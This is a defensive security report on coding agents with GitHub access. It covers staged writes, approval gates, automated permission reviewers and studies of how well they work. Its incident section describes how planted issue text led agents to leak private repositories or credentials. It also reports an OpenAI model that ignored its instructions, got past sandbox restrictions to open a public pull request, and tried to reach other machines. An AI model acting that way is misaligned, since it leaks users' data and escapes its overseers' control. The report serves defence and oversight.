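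Some output types let the agent run the code more directly. With `dispatch-workflow`, the agent can ask to start a particular workflow. GitHub limits this to the default branch unless the owner allows others, and its documentation describes allowing the agent's own new branch so that tests can run there. If the owner allows this for a workflow with powerful credentials, the agent can propose code and have it run with those credentials in the same session. Another type, `approve-workflow-run`, lets the agent approve a run that GitHub is holding for review.

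### Outputs that take effect without review

A person reviews a draft pull request before it is merged, but most other output types take effect without review. If the owner allows the agent to comment, add labels or close issues, the write job carries out these requests as soon as they pass its checks. A comment that contains private code is therefore public before anyone reviews it, and deleting it doesn't help if someone has already copied it.

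An agent can approve a pull request if the owner lets it submit reviews without restricting their type. GitHub recommends limiting reviews to comments. The repository's rules determine whether an agent's approval counts towards a merge.

Merging is now an experimental output type, with a default limit of one merge per run. The write job merges a pull request only if it passes every condition the owner has set, which can include successful tests and an approving review. The job never merges into the repository's default branch, but it can merge into other branches that many projects publish from, such as `release/2.0`.

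An owner can add a human check by storing the write credentials in a GitHub environment, a named group of secrets with its own rules. The rules can require a person to approve the write job before it gets the credentials. The workflow also has a preview setting, called staged mode, in which it lists the changes it would make without making them. The user could run the build fix in this mode a few times before allowing real pull requests.

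### The write job as the component to trust

In this design, a hijacked agent can't push to A directly, but it could change A through a fault in the write job. The job's token can write to any file except workflow files, on any unprotected branch in A. Only the job's own code and settings limit changes to `src/`, one pull request and five files.

One threat in GitHub's specification closely resembles the case of Hardy's compiler. The agent can write to the working directory, where a more privileged component later looks for the repository it should push from. An attacker could have the agent create a directory there whose Git settings name a different repository. The component might then use its own token to push files the attacker chose. To prevent this, the component first consults a directory list that GitHub's compiler wrote before the agent started, and it checks the destination against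 the owner's list before pushing. GitHub acknowledges that a false setting could still redirect an allowed push to the wrong directory.

The specification is also inconsistent about which component holds the token. In its description of this threat, the server that records the agent's requests holds a GitHub token, but in its system diagram the same server has no access to GitHub's API. An owner who relies on the separation should check the compiled workflow to see where each token goes.

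GitHub handles file attachments more carefully. When the agent attaches a file to an issue, a component without write permission reads the file and passes only its contents to the write job. The write job never opens a path that the agent supplied, so the agent can't use it to publish a file that only the write job can read.

The settings need the same protection as the code. The documentation for safe outputs allows patterns such as `org/*` in the list of permitted repositories, and a target of `"*"` lets the agent name any repository. The specification, however, allows only exact names. Until GitHub resolves this difference, writing out each name is safest. Anyone who can change the workflow file can also raise its limits, so the default protection of `.github/` should stay on.

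The detection job adds a check on meaning, which the write job lacks. But it is a language model, and the text it reads could contain instructions from a hijacked agent. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so the two are not independent. An owner can add conventional scanners that search the patch for secrets or known security flaws.

### Costs and failure rates

GitHub's documentation doesn't report how many injected requests get through the checks, how many harmful patches the detection job misses, or how often the checks block legitimate work. The specification explicitly leaves out performance benchmarks. Customers quoted in the public preview announcement talk about time saved and confidence in the product, not about attacks.

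The only overhead GitHub names for safe outputs is one extra job per run. The detection job must also use some of the owner's language-model budget, since it runs a model. A post listed on the page for GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* warns that agentic workflows can lead to large bills if they run on every pull request, but the listing doesn't separate the cost of staging from that of the agent.

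The case for staged writes rests on their design. It is strong for direct changes to the repository, because GitHub rejects a push from an agent without a write credential, even if injected text has misled the agent. It is much weaker for leaks and harmful patches, because stopping them depends on filters whose accuracy GitHub hasn't reported. Owners can partly test these filters by planting harmless instructions in issues, running the workflow in preview mode and counting how many of the resulting requests pass.

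## Who should approve an action outside the agent's scope, and does approval work?

In the build fix, the fault may be in a workflow file or in the private library L. The agent then needs access that the user deliberately withheld, and it can get that access only through an approval gate. Whether the gate protects anything depends on what the approver can see and how many requests they receive.

### Six kinds of gate

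| What the approver allows | When | What the approver sees | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single command | Just before it runs | The command's text, often with the agent's description | What the scripts it starts will do |
| A reusable rule | At a prompt, or in a settings file | A pattern, such as "any `python` command" | Every later command that fits the pattern |
| A whole plan | Before the work starts | The agent's list of intended steps | What the agent will find on the way |
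| A temporary extension of access | When the agent asks for it | The repository, permission and duration | What the agent will do with the access |
| A pull request | Before merging | The changed lines and the test results | The commands the agent ran and the files it read |
| A deployment | Before a release goes out | The version and its destination | Most of the individual changes |

An approver who sees only the text of a command may not be able to tell what it will do, even though a prompt for a single command looks like the most precise of these kinds of approval. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and compiles the project again. What it deletes depends on a file called `Makefile`. In one of the paper's two projects, the command removes only the build directory, and in the other it removes the source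 code and the Git history.

Someone reviewing a pull request can read every changed line, but the pull request doesn't show whether the agent ran a command that deleted a file outside the repository or read a password.

### How people answer prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the product. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that they do engage with plans, although they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

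Developers report different habits when reviewing an agent's permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners, followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely.

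Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of the others). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to consider because heavy users may hear of more incidents.

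Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also examined the approval requests they still received less closely. This is unfortunate because those agents do the most unsupervised work. These findings are all self-reported by volunteers and don't measure how many dangerous requests people approved.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tried to measure whether human approval stops dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, and Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated reviewer, auto mode, on the same commands.

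The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode would have blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode would have blocked all but six of the commands the testers blocked, as well as 800 they approved. Requiring both approvals would have increased the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

Testers also got worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore contributes, but it can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since they missed roughly 83% while still fresh. Reducing the number of prompts would help with the decline but might do little to improve the low initial rate.

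The numbers call for caution because they come from a company's study of its own product, which supported a decision to make that product the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated. Developers might check a command more carefully when it could delete their own work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore needs to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic measured on other data.

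Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison uses real work, but a model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different things.

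People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of these (calculated from the reported differences). They had practised on examples, they read descriptions in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were bad. A developer who sees one bad request after dozens of good ones has a much harder task.

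### Reusable rules

Users can avoid repeated prompts by approving a whole class of commands at once. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as "any `python` command", which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. (It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of those with rules.) A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off.

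Such a rule never expires, like SEAgent's "always allow" exceptions, and isn't tied to the task that prompted it. *From Approval to Abuse* (2026) found that text in a repository can also influence how broad a rule Codex and Claude Code propose. Users should therefore write such rules themselves, for one exact command where possible, instead of accepting the agent's wording.

Rules written in advance don't necessarily improve people's decisions either. In the simulated day, a second group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action, mostly because they put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision until the agent made a request. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved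 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

### How an automated reviewer decides

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a language model that judges each action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version. It sorts actions into three groups:

1. Actions that only read or search, and actions covered by the user's narrower rules, go ahead.
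2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control makes them easy to review and undo.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to the reviewer.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step, which removes most of the false alarms. Very broad rules, such as one that allows any `python` command, don't apply in auto mode because they would let commands skip the reviewer.

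The reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own request, and it doesn't see the results of earlier tool calls, where injected instructions usually appear. The reviewer therefore lacks some useful context. For example, if the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't check where the agent got the job's number.

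By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of branches on the server. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision passes to a person.

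According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan from version 2.1.283. A repository's own settings file can't switch a user's session into auto mode or into the mode that skips approval.

### Why the measured error rates differ so much

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases of overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

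Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a far worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the extent of the action or its risk is not. The requests covered four tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out build files (Machine Heart, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*). The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation.

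| Test | What the reviewer had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Stress test, all actions | Overreach on ambiguous requests | 81.0% |
| Stress test, reviewed actions only | Overreach on ambiguous requests | 70.3% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

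Part of the gap comes from how the study counts misses. In the stress test, 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the reviewer. Ji, Li and colleagues counted the unauthorised edits as misses, which is fair when measuring what the whole system lets through. Excluding these edits only lowers the miss rate to 70.3%.

The choice of cases matters more. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The stress test targeted the boundary between what the user had and hadn't authorised. Ji, Li and colleagues say their figure reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

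The two tests point to the same weakness. When Anthropic examined the reviewer's misses, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the action as dangerous but had mistaken a vague instruction for consent. For example, it treated a user's instruction to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A test made up entirely of vague instructions should produce many more of these errors. False alarms also rose, to 31.9% of the authorised actions that reached the reviewer.

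In the running example, the wording of the user's request therefore affects how well the gate works. A reviewer can compare each action with "Fix the failing build in A on a new branch, and change nothing else", but not with "Sort out A".

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, including whether a repository is public. It did so after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, and the share of those attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Nobody appears to have rerun the stress test on the newer version.

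Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 720 prompt injection attacks on its latest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with the permission checks off, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. The attacks also ran through browser tools, not repository work. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asks for more independent confirmation of the results.

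### Ask, automate or refuse

NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, wants a person to separately approve every action that would break the agent's isolation, such as opening a new network connection. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* rejects approving an action once and letting it run many times, because a connection that was harmless for one purpose may not be harmless for the next.

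The red team proposes prompting only in unusual cases, so the evidence on fatigue is less damaging to its position than it first appears. Its agents may read and write freely in their own workspace, apart from configuration files, and an owner can list other specific operations to allow in advance. The tester study examined people who saw dozens of prompts, so it doesn't directly test a system that shows two a day. But the testers did so badly at the start that there is reason to doubt that limiting prompts to two a day would be enough. NVIDIA cites its red team's experience in support but gives no measurements.

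Anthropic would automate the decision. Its best argument is that the automated reviewer's rate of blocking didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Automation also makes the decision harder to inspect. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offer little transparency or control.

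Even Anthropic doesn't recommend relying on the reviewer everywhere. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The remaining option is to refuse the action outright and make the owner change the policy if the action is necessary. NVIDIA wants this for a company-wide list of sensitive files outside the workspace and for the agent's configuration files, which the agent should be unable to change even with the user's approval. Under Anthropic's similar "hard denies", the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The ceiling in elastic least privilege works the same way.

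If out-of-scope actions are refused outright, the user doesn't have to decide whether to allow them in the middle of a task, when they want the work finished. A hijacked agent also can't put an approval prompt in front of a tired person. But refusal interrupts work. If the build fails because of a workflow file, the user has to edit that file by hand or issue a new token. That is tolerable once a month, but if it happens every day, the user will probably widen the agent's permanent access, which is worse than an occasional prompt.

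The choice should therefore depend on whether someone can undo the action and how often the agent legitimately needs it. An automated reviewer can reasonably decide on frequent actions that stay on the agent's own machine and are easy to reverse. Outright refusal suits actions that are rarely needed and can't be undone, such as publishing private code or deleting a repository. A person then has only a few exceptions to decide, such as whether to grant read access to L for one build fix. Many developers already rule out some kinds of access entirely. Of those who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 56.1% would never give an agent full administrative rights on their machine.

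### Requests that rest on facts

When a person has to approve an action, they need better information than the command and the agent's explanation of it. Grouping related requests is one way to provide it. In the simulation of elastic least privilege, the owner saw a single request for access to 22 private repositories while the agent was doing an issue summary, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts.

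The other remedy is to describe the request using information that the agent didn't write. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which runs each shell command before anyone approves it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, then runs the command there with the network disconnected. It produces a report, typically under one kilobyte, of the files that changed, the protected files that the command read and the connections it attempted. An approver, here a language model, compares the report with the user's task. If the approver objects, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

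The researchers tested this on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 development tasks in which the straightforward approach causes harm. In YoloFS-Ext's 102 tasks, a project tool does something harmful that its name doesn't reveal. Each of these 102 tasks has a harmless twin with the same request and command.

| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
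|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode in this comparison used an OpenAI model as its reviewer instead of Anthropic's, so its results don't measure the product that customers use. The clearest evidence comes from testing Caper's own approver with and without the report. The approver blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins with the report and 61.8% without it, because without the report it could only guess what the command would do. Asking the model to predict the effects from the project's files prevented as much harm as observing them, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

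Caper can't rehearse actions whose effects leave the container, such as a push to GitHub, so the approver has to rely on a list of staged writes for those. Wu, Chen and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt to the system. Their approver was a model, so we don't know whether people would read such reports more carefully than they read commands. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect the changed lines in code were less likely to approve destructive commands unread. This hints that people might read the reports more carefully, but those developers may just be more careful in general.

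For the build fix, the software outside the model could put both exceptions into one request:

```
Task, in the user's words:  Fix the failing build in A
Requested:                  1. Read L (private) for 20 minutes
                            2. Change .github/workflows/build.yml in A
This session has read:      A's issues and build logs
Written partly by:          People outside the project
If you allow both:          The session can read private code
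                            and write to a public repository
Agent's explanation:        [shown separately, marked unverified]
```

Every line except the last comes from the user, GitHub or the session's log. The user should be able to allow one item and refuse the other, since a single "yes" or "no" for the whole batch encourages people to accept a bad item along with the good ones. Salerno and colleagues add that a refusal should show whether the user objects to this one action or to the whole approach. Otherwise the agent may make nearly the same request again.

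The timing of a batch also matters. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of once at the end. In the build fix, the natural point is after the diagnosis, when the agent knows which access the repair needs but hasn't changed anything yet.

### Required review before merging

A pull request is a batch of changes, and a repository owner can set a GitHub rule that blocks merging into the main branch until a certain number of people with write access have approved. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it. If the agent in the running example uses the user's own token, GitHub treats the user as the author, so a sole maintainer has nobody to approve the pull request. If the agent has its own identity, it is the author, and the user can review its work.

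A code-owner rule directs certain files to certain people. The owner lists them in a file called `CODEOWNERS`:

```
/release/    @maintainer
/.github/    @maintainer
```

If the branch also requires code-owner review, a change to the release scripts can't merge until the maintainer approves it, even if others already have. This gives public repository A some of the path control that push rulesets can't provide there. The requirement applies only to merging, so the agent can still push such a change to a branch. The maintainer should also list the `CODEOWNERS` file itself, which the second line covers if the file is in `.github/`.

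When no rule requires human review, many pull requests from agents get little visible attention from people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84.0% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that no human read is probably lower.

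Maintainers seem to choose which changes to examine. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. These projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes. For human contributors, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Skipping review of test changes is questionable when an agent fixes builds, because maintainers rely on the tests to confirm that the fix works. The share of repositories that merge all agents' changes unreviewed fell steadily over the study period.

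When people do review agents' code, they don't appear to be less thorough than they are with other people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, but that pull requests from four of the five agents studied attract more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. The extra discussion could mean that reviewers looked more closely or that the code needed more correction.

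The results of handing the review to another agent aren't encouraging so far. Among 3,109 pull requests, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45.2% of those reviewed only by agents were merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Contributors abandoned 34.9% of the first group and 21.6% of the second. The study attributes the difference to noisy comments with little to act on, although maintainers may also leave weaker proposals to automated reviewers. In any case, an agent's approval shouldn't satisfy a required-review rule, because separation of duty is a problem when the writer and reviewer share a model.

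These studies count comments, review rounds and merges. None planted a harmful change to see whether reviewers would catch it, as Anthropic did with commands, so nobody knows whether a required review stops 14% of bad changes or 90%. Reviewers may do better than people answering permission prompts, because they can see the whole change, take a day over it and ask a colleague. But 69% of the developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and 55% found large changes difficult to review. Limiting the size of an agent's pull request, as the five-file limit in the staged write does, therefore helps the reviewer as well as restricting the agent.

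### Approval before deployment

The last approval step comes after the merge. In repository A, the user can keep the publishing key in a GitHub environment that requires their approval, as with the credentials for a staged write. A job that doesn't use the environment doesn't get the key, so this step is stronger than one that only pauses a script.

The approver typically sees which version is ready to deploy and where it will go. That is enough to stop an unplanned release, such as one that starts at three in the morning after an agent's merge. Deployment approval is a poor time to look for harmful code, because a release may contain dozens of pull requests and the approver will assume that someone has read them. The research on prompts and pull requests doesn't cover deployment approvals, so there is no measured rate for how often approvers catch problems.

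As with separate accounts for writing and reviewing, the gate works only if the agent can't use the approver's credential.

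## Which of these controls would have stopped the known incidents?

Researchers have mostly tested these controls on scenarios they wrote themselves. Published incidents are a useful check on those tests because in each one, an agent was given a request and produced a result the user didn't want. Four are documented in enough detail to compare what the agent could do with what its task needed. Three of these are demonstrations by security researchers, and the fourth happened inside OpenAI with no attacker.

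### An issue summary that exposed private repositories

The attack through D's issues in the running example follows a demonstration from May 2025. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in a public repository. The task needed only read access to those issues. But the agent used GitHub's MCP server, which works on the user's account (heise online, *Attack via GitHub MCP server*), so it could also read the user's private repositories.

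The researchers had planted one of the issues. It led the agent to read private repositories and open a public pull request that revealed the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers used demo repositories, so no real data leaked.

Invariant Labs reports no fix from GitHub and argues that patching the server could not solve the problem, because the server's code wasn't at fault. It recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs. It considers ordinary tokens too rigid for this and instead offers a rule in its own product that blocks the second of two tool calls if they name different repositories.

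This rule is easy to set up because nobody has to label which data is private. However, it would stop the user from comparing issues in A and D, or from reading private library L to repair A. An issue summary needs only one repository, so a single-repository token does no harm there.

### Credentials taken from workflow jobs

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed a group of attacks he named "Comment and Control". He worked with two Johns Hopkins University researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The attacks affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

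These agents review pull requests or work on issues inside workflow jobs. They need to read the proposed change or the issue, and they usually need to post a comment. The jobs also contained GitHub tokens and keys for paid services such as the language model. The software that calls the model needs the model key, but the agent has no reason to read it. Text that a stranger wrote in a pull request or issue led each agent to reveal credentials on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them.

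These were demonstrations too. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic paid the researchers $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount. None of the companies published an advisory, so people using older versions may not have known about the risk.

Guan writes, in an account reposted by ThreatCluster, that Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, blocked one shell command and added security warnings to its documentation. Anthropic also stated that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection." A follow-up paper, *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports that Google fixed a flaw of this kind in its Gemini action, and that GitHub acknowledged the researchers' reports and paid a bounty.

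Blocking a command removes one way to reach the credentials but leaves them in the job. Microsoft (2026) later described a separate weakness in Anthropic's Claude Code Action involving the agent's file-reading tool. An attacker who can influence the agent might steer that tool towards sensitive files on the machine running the job.

### A private file in a public comment

GitHub Agentic Workflows already stages an agent's writes, so a leak from it is especially informative. In July 2026, the AI security company Noma Security disclosed one, which it named GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow was meant to answer the issue automatically, according to MCP Directory's *GitLost*.

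That task required the agent to read the issue and the public repository and to post a comment, but the agent could also read a private repository. Noma wrote an issue that led the agent to post the private repository's README (the file that introduces a project) in the public issue thread. Noma released a record of the workflow run as evidence.

A workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN covers only the repository that contains the workflow, so whoever configured this workflow had presumably given the agent a broader credential. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to these excessive permissions and a safeguard that failed. It notes that GitHub's guidance already recommended least privilege and separate jobs for write operations.

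GitHub had neither fixed the flaw in code nor documented it when the story broke, according to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*. Noma said no code fix was possible. That may be true of prompt injection, but an owner can fix the excessive access by replacing the credential with a narrower one.

### A result posted to public GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work unattended for very long periods. In an evaluation, the model attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement to the training method.

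OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions tell participants to open a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. To do so, it got past sandbox restrictions meant to block outside access. The task never required writing to GitHub. OpenAI doesn't say which credential the model used to open the pull request.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record submissions, which went from 3,030 to 2,890 training steps, cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same benchmark. The damage was modest, since the leak was a useful training method and contained no secrets that anyone could abuse, but OpenAI couldn't undo the leak.

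OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session to alert the user. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though it gives no figures.

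### Five controls against four incidents

The table shows whether each control would have stopped each incident if nothing else about the incident had changed. The verdicts are this report's analysis of the published accounts, not findings of the researchers or companies involved. The combination rule is Meta's Rule of Two.

| Control | GitHub MCP | Comment and Control | GitLost | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
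| Narrower repository scope | Yes. A token for the public repository could not have read the private ones. | Partly. A stolen GitHub token would do less damage, but the agent could still reveal it and the model key. | Yes. The agent could not have read the private README. | Perhaps. GitHub rejects pull requests from credentials that lack permission, if the model had no better credential. |
| Combination rule | Yes. The session had read a stranger's issue and private data, so it could not open a public pull request. | Perhaps. The rule would have to treat credentials in the job as private data. | Yes. The session could not post a comment after reading both the issue and the private file. | Unlikely. The model got past the sandbox and might have bypassed the component that enforces the rule. |
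| Shorter token life | No. The agent read the issue and leaked the data in one session. | No. The agent revealed credentials that were still valid, though expiry would limit later use. | No. Each run of the workflow needs a valid token. | Unlikely. Software normally renews access during a long task. |
| Staged writes | Yes. An issue summary needs no pull request, so the owner would not allow one. | Partly. The agent would have no write token to reveal, but a comment could contain the model key. | No. The product already staged writes, and comments were an allowed type. | Perhaps. The owner could allow only Slack, if no GitHub write credential was within reach. |
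| Human approval | Perhaps. The user would have to read the prompts and notice the private repositories. | Perhaps. A reviewer might notice a key in a comment but would not see everything in the job's log. | Perhaps. A reviewer would have to recognise the text as private. | No. The model went around the restriction instead of asking. |

Published sources directly support two of these verdicts. Parkinson and colleagues reach the same verdict on repository scope for the GitHub MCP attack. On human approval, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking could have prevented the same attack, but that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". Claude Desktop asks for confirmation by default, so an approval step already existed. Testers in Anthropic's study blocked few dangerous commands, so approval gets no better than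 "perhaps" for any incident.

Approval can also come too early. Fendley and colleagues describe workflows that a stranger can't start, so a maintainer has to read the stranger's issue or comment and then start the agent. Doing so approves the run before anyone knows what the agent will do, and the agent may receive text that the maintainer never saw.

### What the agent revealed, and how it got out

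Narrower repository scope would clearly have stopped two of the four incidents, and it might have stopped or limited the other two. The combination rule would also clearly have stopped two, but it needs software that tracks everything the agent reads, whereas GitHub itself enforces a token's scope.

In every incident, the agent had access to some information and a way to publish it. Considering these two conditions separately shows why limiting the agent's scope helps so often.

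| Incident | What became public | Did the task need access to it? | How it got out | Did the task need that? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP | Private repository data | No | Public pull request | No |
| Comment and Control | Keys and tokens | No | Comments and other public output | Yes, comments |
| GitLost | A private README | No | Public comment | Yes |
| OpenAI | The model's own result | Yes | Public pull request | No |

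Every row contains at least one "no", so access that closely matched the task would have prevented all four leaks. However, a repository's permission settings cover only part of that access. In Comment and Control, the unnecessary access was to credentials on the job's machine. To remove that access, an owner has to keep the credentials somewhere else, as GitHub Agentic Workflows does with its credential proxies. None of the five controls in the comparison does this on its own.

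In OpenAI's case, the unnecessary access was a route out of the sandbox and some credential that GitHub accepted. A limit that GitHub enforces would have held after the sandbox failed. In a similar example from one of OpenAI's replays, the model looked for a missing resource and connected to other machines ("pods" on a shared computing cluster) that belonged to the same user. It also tried to connect to other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but most likely the model didn't have permission. The new monitor missed this episode, which OpenAI rated as low severity.

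GitLost and Comment and Control also show the limits of controlling writes. In both, the agent could publish information through the kind of comment it was supposed to post. An owner who checked only for excessive write permissions in the GitLost workflow might have found nothing wrong.

### Where expiry would have changed nothing

Token expiry would have been the least effective of the five controls. In the GitHub MCP and GitLost cases, nobody needed to steal the token, and any token that lasted long enough for the task would also have allowed the leak.

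Comment and Control did involve stolen credentials, so expiry would have reduced the damage afterwards. A stolen GITHUB_TOKEN stops working when its job ends, though Praetorian's researcher needed only about a second to misuse one. A key for a language model may keep working until someone revokes it. Short lifetimes are therefore still useful for credentials that an agent might leak.

OpenAI's model spent about an hour getting past the sandbox. If it depended on a GitHub token issued at the start, a one-hour expiry might have prevented the pull request by luck. Expiry isn't reliable protection, though, because the software around a long-running agent normally renews its token.

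### Harm within the permissions a task needs

Each of the four leaks depended on at least one permission that the task did not require, but small changes to the tasks would allow leaks that use only required permissions. For example, if the GitLost workflow had to answer customers' questions using private documentation, it would need both to read the private repository and to post public comments. The GitLost row would then no longer contain a "no", and a narrower token could not prevent the leak. The combination rule would still stop the leak, but only by preventing the agent from answering at all.

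Parkinson and colleagues suggest two ways to let such work continue. An owner can approve an exception for each use, or a trusted process can remove the sensitive parts and pass the rest to a separate session. They warn that starting a new session isn't enough if it reads the same private data again. In the customer support example, someone could prepare approved answers and give the agent access only to those. For a build fix that depends on private library L, preparing a safe extract would be harder, because the agent may need the library's actual code.

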